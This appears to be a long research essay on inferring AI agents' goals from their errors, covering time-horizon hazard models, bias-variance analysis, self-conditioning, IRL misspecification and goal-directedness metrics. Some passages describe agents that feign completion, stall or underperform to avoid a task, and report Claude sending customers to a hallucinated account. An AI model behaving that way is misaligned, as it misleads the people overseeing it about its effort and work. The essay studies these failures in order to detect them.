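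Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of how success falls with length. In every minute of the task, counted in human working time, the agent has the same chance λ of making a fatal error. It has to get through all t minutes to succeed, so

P(success) = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), with h = ln 2 / λ

The half-life h is the same as the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the length at which 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8, which gives

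t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

A Boltzmann agent would behave this way if it faced similar choices every minute and could not recover from a wrong one. The ratio of the two horizons is therefore a rough test of whether independent noise describes failures on long tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, fits a constant hazard poorly. On its first set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model would also fail 6% of 27-minute tasks under a constant hazard, but it failed about 20%.

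These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, though with a constant hazard even 110 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR also published both figures before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. But other models deviate from a constant hazard in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with 3.1 times under a constant hazard.

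Newer figures don't allow a more precise check. On a larger set of tasks, METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 103 minutes. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6. That model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show where it starts to fail.

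### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The gap between the two horizons does not by itself rule out a constant hazard. Ord pointed out in a footnote that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human work. Suppose that, at every length, an agent practically never fails on half of the tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half. At 27 minutes, it completes all the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, it still completes all the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones, or 50% overall. These are the figures for Opus 4.5, although the hazard is constant within every task. (The example is too simple for longer tasks, because the success rate would never fall below 50%.)

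Tasks of similar length differ widely in how often an agent succeeds at them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If all these tasks had the same half-life, all six runs would have the same outcome on at most 7% of them.

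This matters to an observer who wants to know whether an agent is trying. Suppose the agent fails the same two-hour task six times. If an agent that is trying has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, six failures favour "not trying" by 64 to 1. But if an agent that is trying fails every time on a third of these tasks, as GPT-5 did, six failures favour "not trying" by only about 3 to 1, and more attempts at the same task would barely change that ratio.

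### Running a task twice

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. He was persuaded by a new analysis that had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. He found Opus 4.5 puzzling because the large gap between its horizons suggested a κ close to the human one, but its fitted κ was similar to other models'. A κ of 0.6 would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes.

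Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot establish a falling hazard. As tasks get longer, easy ones make up a larger share of the successes, so the overall failure rate per minute can fall even if the rate is constant within each task. Zhao proves that tasks with different constant hazards can reproduce the kind of curve METR fits whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon.

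Repeated runs give more information about the hazard. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two separate runs both succeed is exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−2λt), which is also the chance of completing one task twice as long with the same hazard. This equality also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks if the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, two fresh starts are riskier than one run twice as long, so the single task with the same chance of success as the two runs must be at least twice as long. If the hazard rises, that task is at most twice as long.

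In METR's data, Zhao's median estimates put the matching task for the strongest models at only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. On METR's first set of tasks, the result held for all five of these models when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which reduces the influence of shared technical faults. On the larger set, three of five models passed the same check, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

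If early mistakes caused later ones, one would expect the hazard to rise. But it would also appear to rise if longer tasks were harder per minute, because METR does not test the same task at several lengths. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by giving an agent the first hour, the first two hours and the whole of the same project, with many runs of each.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

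Horizons record only whether an agent succeeded. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails tends to fail in the same way each time. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from the average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors average out completely.

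In the software tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, for example, an agent tries to fix a fault in a real program, and unit tests check the result. If a test passes in 70% of runs, its mean squared error is 0.30, made up of a squared bias of 0.3², or 0.09, and a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Across many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a failed test would pass in another run.

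For multiple-choice questions, each run gives a probability for every option. Hägele and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the runs and turn the result back into probabilities. The bias term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the right answer to this average. The variance term is the mean divergence from the average to each run.

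Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning in all the models tested: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. On the software tasks, it rose with the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, but the difference also appeared between runs of the same question. When these runs were split at the median length, error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

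This comparison controls for question difficulty, but longer reasoning may still result from uncertainty rather than cause it. A model that happens to start badly may write more and then guess. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning predicts inconsistent errors but does not necessarily cause them.

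Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, however, error-incoherence stayed the same or increased with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, so an increase in error-incoherence means that bias fell faster than variance, not that the model became less reliable.

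Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks learned where that point was more quickly than they learned to move steadily towards it. The goal is known here, and the larger networks' errors are mostly inconsistent attempts to reach it.

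The researchers drew 320 answers to each question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. In the unit-test example, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.21 to about 0.05 and leave the squared bias at 0.09. An observer who watches many independent runs can reduce variance in a similar way, but an agent at work often can't, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone and tried again.

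### What the variance leaves open

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance as a failure to pursue any objective consistently. They conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal. There are good reasons to doubt their interpretations of both bias and variance.

A model that lacks a skill will fail the same way every time, whatever its goal. The GPT-5 agent always failed a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, but it need not have had a different goal on those tasks. If it succeeded around 50% of the time on the third with mixed results, its error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) across the whole group was at most about 17%, so by that measure most of its error was bias.

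High variance can also hide a stable goal. An agent whose goal is to avoid a task might refuse in one run, falsely claim to have finished in another and stall in a third. To detect the shared goal, an observer would have to compare what the actions achieve, because a unit test would show only that all three runs failed.

Another objection is that the tasks have clear right answers, which leaves little room for a badly specified goal. Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this. They split bias into how far the model deviates from its training objective and how far that objective deviates from what its designers intended. They expect capable models to reduce the first part, along with the variance. The second part could then dominate if the training objective is wrong. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often training instils the wrong goal.

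Random errors need not be Boltzmann noise. The Boltzmann model also requires serious errors to be rarer than minor ones, and splitting errors into bias and variance does not measure how serious they are. Suppose a programming agent sometimes leaves a spare file behind and sometimes deletes the user's data. If it did both equally often and unpredictably, the variance could be high, but a Boltzmann model would badly underestimate how often it deletes data.

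In multiple-choice tests, all wrong answers get the same score, so Boltzmann's formula predicts that a model will choose each wrong option equally often. A researcher could check this by running each question 30 or more times. If most errors fall on one tempting option, the model's choices depend on how plausible an answer looks, which a single β cannot represent.

To test whether agents on long tasks make fewer mistakes when mistakes do more harm, an experimenter could give an agent the same files twice, once with a backup and once without. Deleting the wrong file does much less harm when there is a backup, so a noise model predicts more wrong deletions in that case. If the agent deletes the wrong file equally often in both cases, its errors probably come from confusing one file with another.

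### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one mistake makes the next more likely, using a task so simple that a model should hardly ever fail. The model had a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. It didn't need to plan, and everything it had to remember was in its context.

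Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the initial group, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Wrong earlier totals do not explain this decline, because Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was wrong.

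To separate the effect of the models' mistakes from any difficulty with longer text, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share of errors in them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were almost as accurate as at the start. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for larger models.

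Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. The experiment changed only the earlier answers, so it is strong evidence that later errors depend on earlier ones. A noise model would fit only if β fell as errors accumulated.

An observer can misjudge an agent's goal if he ignores that one mistake makes the next more likely. Suppose an agent that is trying to add correctly errs 5% of the time after a clean history and 40% of the time after a mistake, while an agent that doesn't care errs half the time. If the observer assumes a constant 5% error rate, four mistakes in a row favour the hypothesis that the agent doesn't care by 10,000 to 1. If he knows that the error rate rises after a mistake, they favour it by only about 20 to 1.

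The result was different for models trained to reason before answering. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Reinforcement learning may have made them pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They may also have been protected because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Cutting old turns from the context helped models without this training, which supports the second explanation. Asking models to check their previous answers helped much less, and they sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

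Removing the history works here because only the running total matters, but in most long projects an agent has to know what it has already tried. To check for the effect in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, for example, an agent kept rewriting its search and paging through irrelevant results.

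These percentages are weaker evidence than the adding experiment, since an agent can repeat an action just because it faces the same obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that the classification was subjective. The tendency may be weaker in newer agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared transcripts of failed runs and found that later models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

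Some lasting effects of an error do not require a new error model. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, an observer who plans from the real state of the computer will take the missing file into account. In self-conditioning, however, the earlier wrong answers do not change the correct next action, so an observer can represent their effect only if the error model includes what the agent has written.

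### An account that did not exist

Language models also make false claims, a failure known as hallucination. If an agent acts on an invented fact, its behaviour may fit a false-belief model. But a false claim is not necessarily a belief in the sense that inverse planning needs. For it to count as one, the agent should keep treating the claim as true, act on it consistently, and give the same answer when the question is reworded.

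*Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office. They told it that it owned a vending machine and should generate profits. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic reports that Claude took payments through the payment app Venmo, but for a time told customers to send money to an account it had hallucinated.

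An observer who assumed Claude knew the account was fictitious would struggle to explain why it sent customers there if it wanted to make a profit. If Claude believed the account was its own, sending them there was a sensible way to get paid. That single false belief would also explain several wrong instructions.

The incident fits the first requirement, since Claude apparently kept using the invented account with more than one customer. However, it may just have copied the account details from its earlier messages or notes, much as the models in the adding task continued their own mistakes. A shopkeeper who believed the account existed would also expect money to arrive there, and would investigate when none did. Repeating the account details does not show that Claude expected any payments.

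Some of Claude's other mistakes are harder to explain by a false belief. It set prices without research and sold some items at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Boltzmann noise does not easily explain this missed sale. With values in dollars and β at 0.1, an agent would pass up a profit of $85 about once in 5,000 times, but a profit of $5 more than a third of the time. A single anecdote can't refute the model, but it shows why the size of the loss from an error matters as well as how often errors happen.

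Tech.co's *Anthropic AI Claude Pretended It Was Human During Experiment* reports that Claude also hallucinated an entire conversation. This would be a false belief about the past, which an observer could test for by looking for later decisions that depended on it. If Claude had invented a promise from a supplier, for example, it should have planned for the delivery. If it mentioned the conversation once and then ordered the same goods elsewhere, the invention would explain only that one message.

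In some of the agent failures that Sinha and colleagues examined, the agent misjudged its progress on the basis of its own earlier output. In one ALFWorld run, it fell into a pattern of omitting from its notes which objects it had visited and what it had found there. An agent that plans from such notes might search the same places again, which would make sense given what the notes omit. These failures come closer to showing whether agents' mistakes fit the error models than a simple hallucination rate would, because that rate counts false statements without showing whether they guide later actions.

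When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every run. If the facts an agent invents vary as much, they are not stable features of the model. But an invented fact can differ between runs and still persist within a single run. In another run of Project Vend, Claude might have invented a different payment account and then given it to every customer.

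An error model for this case would draw a belief b once and keep it for the whole run:

P(actions | g) = Σ_b P(b) × Π_t P(aₜ | sₜ, b, g)

Here sₜ is the real situation at step t. The changing beliefs would appear as variance across many runs, but within a run they would produce the same lasting confusion as in the agent that mistakes a junction for its mirror image. An observer who fitted a noise model to the average of many runs would miss this confusion.

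An experimenter could test whether the error model fits by stopping an agent just after it invents a fact, then continuing several copies from that point. She would leave one copy unchanged and delete the invented statement from another's context. If the second copy soon asserts the same fact again, the language model itself probably supplies it, and it should also turn up in new runs. If the fact disappears, it existed only in the text.

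The observer could ask further copies about the fact in different words, or show them a bank record that contradicts it. An agent with a revisable false belief should give the same answer to each version of the question and change its behaviour once it sees the record. If the answer depends on the wording, she would do better to predict each action from the exact text in the context than to assign the agent one belief for the whole task. That text is usually easier to obtain than a belief decoded from activations, though an agent can write down a fact and then fail to act on it.

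## Goal inference when the error model is wrong or has to be learned

An observer can use a slightly wrong error model and still infer the right goal. Several theorems show how wrong the model can be before the inference fails. If the standard models are too far off, the observer can try to learn a better one from the agent's behaviour, skills or training. A more basic problem then arises, because the observer cannot separate an agent's goal from its errors using behaviour alone.

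### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner also produces the agent's mistakes, so it serves as the error model. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

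An observer can always choose a planner that produces the agent's policy π, whatever the reward function is, so they can't rule out any goal from behaviour alone. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because π already covers what the agent would do in every state.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation of a policy can be. The table applies these pairs to KataGo, the Go program that loses ring-shaped groups.

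| Planner | Reward | What a lost ring would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same policy for every reward | 0 for everything | KataGo has no preferences, so the loss is not a mistake |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for all others | KataGo wanted to make exactly those moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for all others | KataGo always makes the move it likes least |

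Any pair that produces π contains enough information to reconstruct it, so the pair can't be much simpler than π. Each pair in the table consists of π and a few extra lines of code. The pair the observer is looking for probably needs more code, because it also has to specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

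Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If p and R produce π, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before applying p. For example, an agent that wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one that wants to lose but is extremely bad at it. An assistant that acted on the wrong pair could do serious harm. For any policy the assistant followed, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour would make the assistant lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

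The claim that the intended pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mostly about people. The claim may not hold for a trained network. The shortest description of the network's policy might be its training program and data, and that program contains a reward function. Training would then be the planner, and the training reward would be R. This sensible pair might be as simple as the absurd ones but not much simpler, so simplicity would still give the observer little reason to prefer it. The training reward also may not be the goal that the network learned, as with the CoinRun agents.

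To choose between the pairs, the observer needs an assumption that does not come from the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. One example is Boltzmann rationality, which excludes the first and third planners in the table because it makes better actions more likely. The reward in the second row still fits if β is high, but it has to list KataGo's move in every position. Once the observer has settled on a planner, a preference for simple rewards counts heavily against such a list.

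### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when an observer who assumes the wrong error model for an agent will still infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They assume the observer has seen enough behaviour to know the agent's policy exactly.

An observer who assumes that the agent is always optimal has no guarantee of inferring the right optimal policies, whatever kind of errors the agent makes. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model has that guarantee if and only if the agent's most likely actions in every state are exactly the optimal ones. The mistakes needn't follow Boltzmann's formula. For example, the guarantee can hold for an agent that takes the right turn 40% of the time and each of three wrong turns 20% of the time, even if one of the wrong turns is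 fatal and the other two hardly matter.

A network that always takes its highest-scoring action breaks this condition with every mistake, because its most likely action in that state is a wrong one. The chess network's repetitions are such mistakes, and an observer who could choose any reward function would infer one that makes them optimal. Restricting the observer to a short list of plausible goals helps prevent this, since "win, but repeat positions when ahead" would probably not be on the list.

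The language model in the grid world comes closer to meeting the condition. Nearly all its moves in the smallest mazes were optimal, so its most likely move was probably optimal in most states there. But it could usually choose a suboptimal move in a few states without lowering the average much, and the guarantee requires every state to meet the condition.

An inferred reward can have the right optimal policies and still rank imperfect policies wrongly, which matters if someone uses it to train an imperfect agent. A wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is sure to leave this ranking correct. An observer who takes β to be 1 when it is really 2 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which doesn't change the ranking. But with only a few observed actions, a wrong β can still make the observer far too confident, as it did at the junction.

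Skalse and Abate also found that the guarantee fails if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics, but they presumed that a small error would do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that it can do a great deal. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

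A version of their example with numbers shows why. An agent can go straight to its destination, which is worth 1, or take a two-step detour, which is worth 0, and it goes straight. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits the observer's assumption gives −890 for the first step of the detour and 1,000 for the second. The observer then values the detour at −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so this reward function explains the agent's choice perfectly. But with the agent's real discount factor, the detour would be worth −890 + 900 = 10, and an agent with this reward function would take it.

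Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for any move to the right, so an agent that believes the floor is slippery behaves the same under both. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward discourages going right and the second encourages it.

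These are worst cases. The detour's reward function contains two huge rewards that almost cancel, and few agents are likely to have such a goal. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate note that the discounting problem disappears if only one transition has a reward, and the goal of reaching a particular square in a maze is nearly that simple. A better error model doesn't automatically avoid the problem, though. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the results on discounting and dynamics to a wide class of behavioural models.

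### A known goal and an unknown world model

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still not know what the agent expects its actions to do in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues study this problem for agents that are "grounded", meaning they correctly predict the effects of their decisions in the environment where they trained.

In one of their examples, an AI system chooses between two treatments, aiming to maximize good outcomes. In training, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. For the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. Doctors then start giving every patient an additional drug that keeps blood pressure at the good level.

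One world model that fits the training data perfectly implies that treatment 1 will now succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%. Another fits equally well and implies 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The data show how the treatments work for patients who already had good blood pressure, but not how they would work for other patients if a drug gave them good blood pressure. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the system will choose, and shouldn't conclude that its goal has changed if it chooses treatment 0.

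Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, he can rule out treatment 0 if

P₁(good pressure, success) + P₀(good pressure, failure) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are probabilities among training patients who received treatment 1 and treatment 0. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It could exceed 1 only if more than half of the training patients already had good blood pressure. Past behaviour is therefore most informative about situations that were common in training, which is why ordinary Pong games revealed so little about the altered ones.

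Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. These results assume that the agent always makes the best decision according to its world model. If the agent also makes planning errors, the observer can rule out even less.

### Learning the planner

An observer could train a network to copy the agent's planning instead of choosing an error model by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using a differentiable planner, a network built to imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. The planner takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because every step is differentiable, the observer can adjust both the planner and the rewards until the policy matches the agent's actions.

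The method was tested on simulated agents with known biases. Some planned only a short way ahead, some discounted the future inconsistently, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their actions would work. The agents' rewards were also known, so the inferred rewards could be checked against them.

The method needs further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. Shah and colleagues tried two sets, both of which require the agent to plan in the same way across tasks. In the first, the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, fits the planner to those tasks, and keeps it fixed while inferring the rewards in the rest. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the agent is close to rational. The observer first trains the planner to imitate a rational agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Starting near rationality makes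 the observer unlikely to infer the opposite of the agent's goal, paired with a planner that always acts against the goal it is given.

The learned planner sometimes inferred rewards better than a model that assumed the wrong bias, but this gain was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a network that approximates one.

This result may be less discouraging when the observed agent is itself a network. An exact planner isn't necessarily the right standard then, and a planner trained in the same way as the agent might share some of its errors. But shared errors are useful only if they depend on the goal in the same way for both the planner and the agent. For example, a planner that had learned to misjudge rings as KataGo does would have to misjudge them in the same way when its goal was to lose.

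### Measuring skill before judging effort

With a language model, the observer can often test the necessary skills one at a time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

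The full-use score is the score the model would get if it fully used its skills. A model with poor skills can therefore be fully goal-directed and still do badly.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers estimate the full-use score as follows:

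1. They ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, with nothing else to do, and record its errors over many trials.
2. They take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and add errors drawn at random from that record.
3. They choose the two blocks that now seem tallest and note how tall the tower would really be.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose there are five blocks, with heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower that averages 15 cm, and the two tallest make a tower of 17.5 cm. If the simulation gives 17.3 cm and the model's own towers average 16.4 cm, the model improves on random choice by 1.4 cm and the simulation by 2.3 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.4/2.3, or 0.61. The errors in the simulation come from the model itself, so the researchers don't have to assume that they follow Boltzmann's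 formula or any other.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and in tasks that involved measuring blocks, their shortfall was small enough that it could have been chance. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because these often invented the results of their own actions.

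The interpretation depends on whether the separate tests cover every skill the task requires. A model might estimate one height well but mix up five, or not know when it has measured enough. Everitt and colleagues report that their scores reflect more than a general decline in performance over long texts, but that doesn't rule out these specific weaknesses. KataGo is the clearest example of the danger, because someone who tested only its ability to save ordinary groups would predict that it could also save rings and interpret every lost ring as a lack of effort.

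A second difficulty is that the separate tests also depend on effort. If a model measures each block only once, both in the single-block test and while building a tower, its measured skill is low and its goal-directedness score could be 1. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in the single-block test as a measure of goal-directedness, so that test cannot measure skill alone. It is reasonable to assume that a model does its best when it has only one thing to do, but this is another normative assumption.

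A shortfall might also mean the model has a second goal, such as finishing quickly. An experimenter could check this by adding a command that takes twenty measurements in one step and returns their average. If the towers then reached the full-use height, the model had probably been avoiding the extra steps. If they stayed too short, it more likely has trouble using the estimates.

### Watching the agent learn

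Most methods of goal inference assume that the agent's policy is fixed. During training, a network's policy keeps changing, and developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different stages. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) considers an observer who has a series of a learner's policies and some recorded behaviour for each. He looks for the reward function that explains how each policy changed into the next. In the simplest case, each update moves the weights θ in the direction that most increases the expected reward J:

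θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ∇J(θₜ; R)

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of each change. For every candidate reward R, the observer can calculate which way the weights should have moved and compare that with how they did move. The network can still be playing badly, because only the direction of the change matters. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's states and actions, but it assumes that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it.

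How much an observer can infer depends on the kind of learner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) compare two kinds, including no-regret learners, whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero as they gain experience. An observer can predict such a learner's best action nearly as well as the learner does, just by assuming that its latest action is the best one. But the observer can't always find out how much worse the other actions are. If the learner tries three buttons and settles on the first, the second might be almost as good or worth nothing, and the learner has no reason to keep pressing it in either case.

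A Boltzmann learner never stops making mistakes, even as its estimates improve, and the frequencies of its mistakes are informative about the rewards. Suppose β is 1 and the learner ends up pressing one button 73% of the time and another 27%. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, or e to 1, so the first button is worth 1 unit more than the second. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives another example of a mistake that helps the observer. A rational agent steps away from a dangerous hole whatever the two rewards near it are worth, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer must know the rule behind such mistakes to learn from them.

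For a trained network, inference from updates is of limited use because it recovers the reward that drove training, which the developers usually know already. A CoinRun agent's checkpoints, for example, are no better than the finished agent for telling whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level.

Training checkpoints may be more useful for studying the errors. If a mistake becomes rarer with training, it probably comes from a lack of skill rather than from the goal. The chess network's repetitions, which come from its input format, should persist however long it trains. A Pong agent might come to rely more on the opponent's paddle even as its score improves. An observer could group mistakes by how they change between checkpoints and fit a separate error model to each group.

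### Behaviour as a short program

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, predict behaviour without inferring goals. People often follow scripts, such as waiting for a green light before crossing the road, and an onlooker can predict what a pedestrian will do without knowing where she is going. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write many short Python programs that might have produced the observed actions. Each program predicts one action at every step. The probability that it gives to an action a is

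P(a | program) = 1 − ε if the program predicts a, and ε / (A − 1) otherwise

where A is the number of possible actions and ε is a small error rate. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with a prior that favours shorter programs, and ROTE uses the most probable programs to predict the next action. With five actions and ε at 0.1, each step that one program predicts correctly and another does not favours the first by 0.9/0.025, or 36 to 1. A few steps are therefore often enough to choose between them.

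Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and in a simulated household where a robot helps with chores. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included imitation learning and a system that infers beliefs and goals. It also predicted people's moves in the grid world about as well as other people did. Ten hand-written programs controlled the artificial agents in the grid world, which favoured ROTE because it looks for programs. The household test is more convincing because a language model controlled the robot.

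A program can directly describe a shortcut, such as "move towards the height of the opponent's paddle" in Pong. But the observer would still have to alter the game to rule out "move towards the ball".

This approach is limited because a program doesn't distinguish mistakes from intended actions. "Run right and jump over obstacles" predicts the CoinRun agent's moves well, but someone who wanted to help the agent would not know from it whether to bring the agent the coin or clear its path. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the program describes π without dividing it into a planner and a reward. An observer might avoid this problem by requiring programs to take a goal as an input, but would then need to see the agent pursue different goals to check that the program's mistakes change correctly with the goal.

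### What an observer of a network can do

Someone who studies people sees a limited number of actions from each person, in situations that never exactly recur. An observer with a copy of a network can restart it from the same state a thousand times, measure how likely each action is, and check whether the most likely action is the best one, as the Boltzmann model requires. Reruns also separate random slips from mistakes that recur every time. But reruns alone are not enough to infer the goal, because the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already knows the entire policy and still can't infer it.

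The training settings rule out some ways an error model can be wrong, because they specify the exact input format, the dynamics of the training environment and the discount factor. Researchers who study people have to estimate the discount rate, and their estimates vary widely. Even so, a network may not act as if it discounted at the rate used in training, especially if it can't plan far enough ahead for distant rewards to affect its choices.

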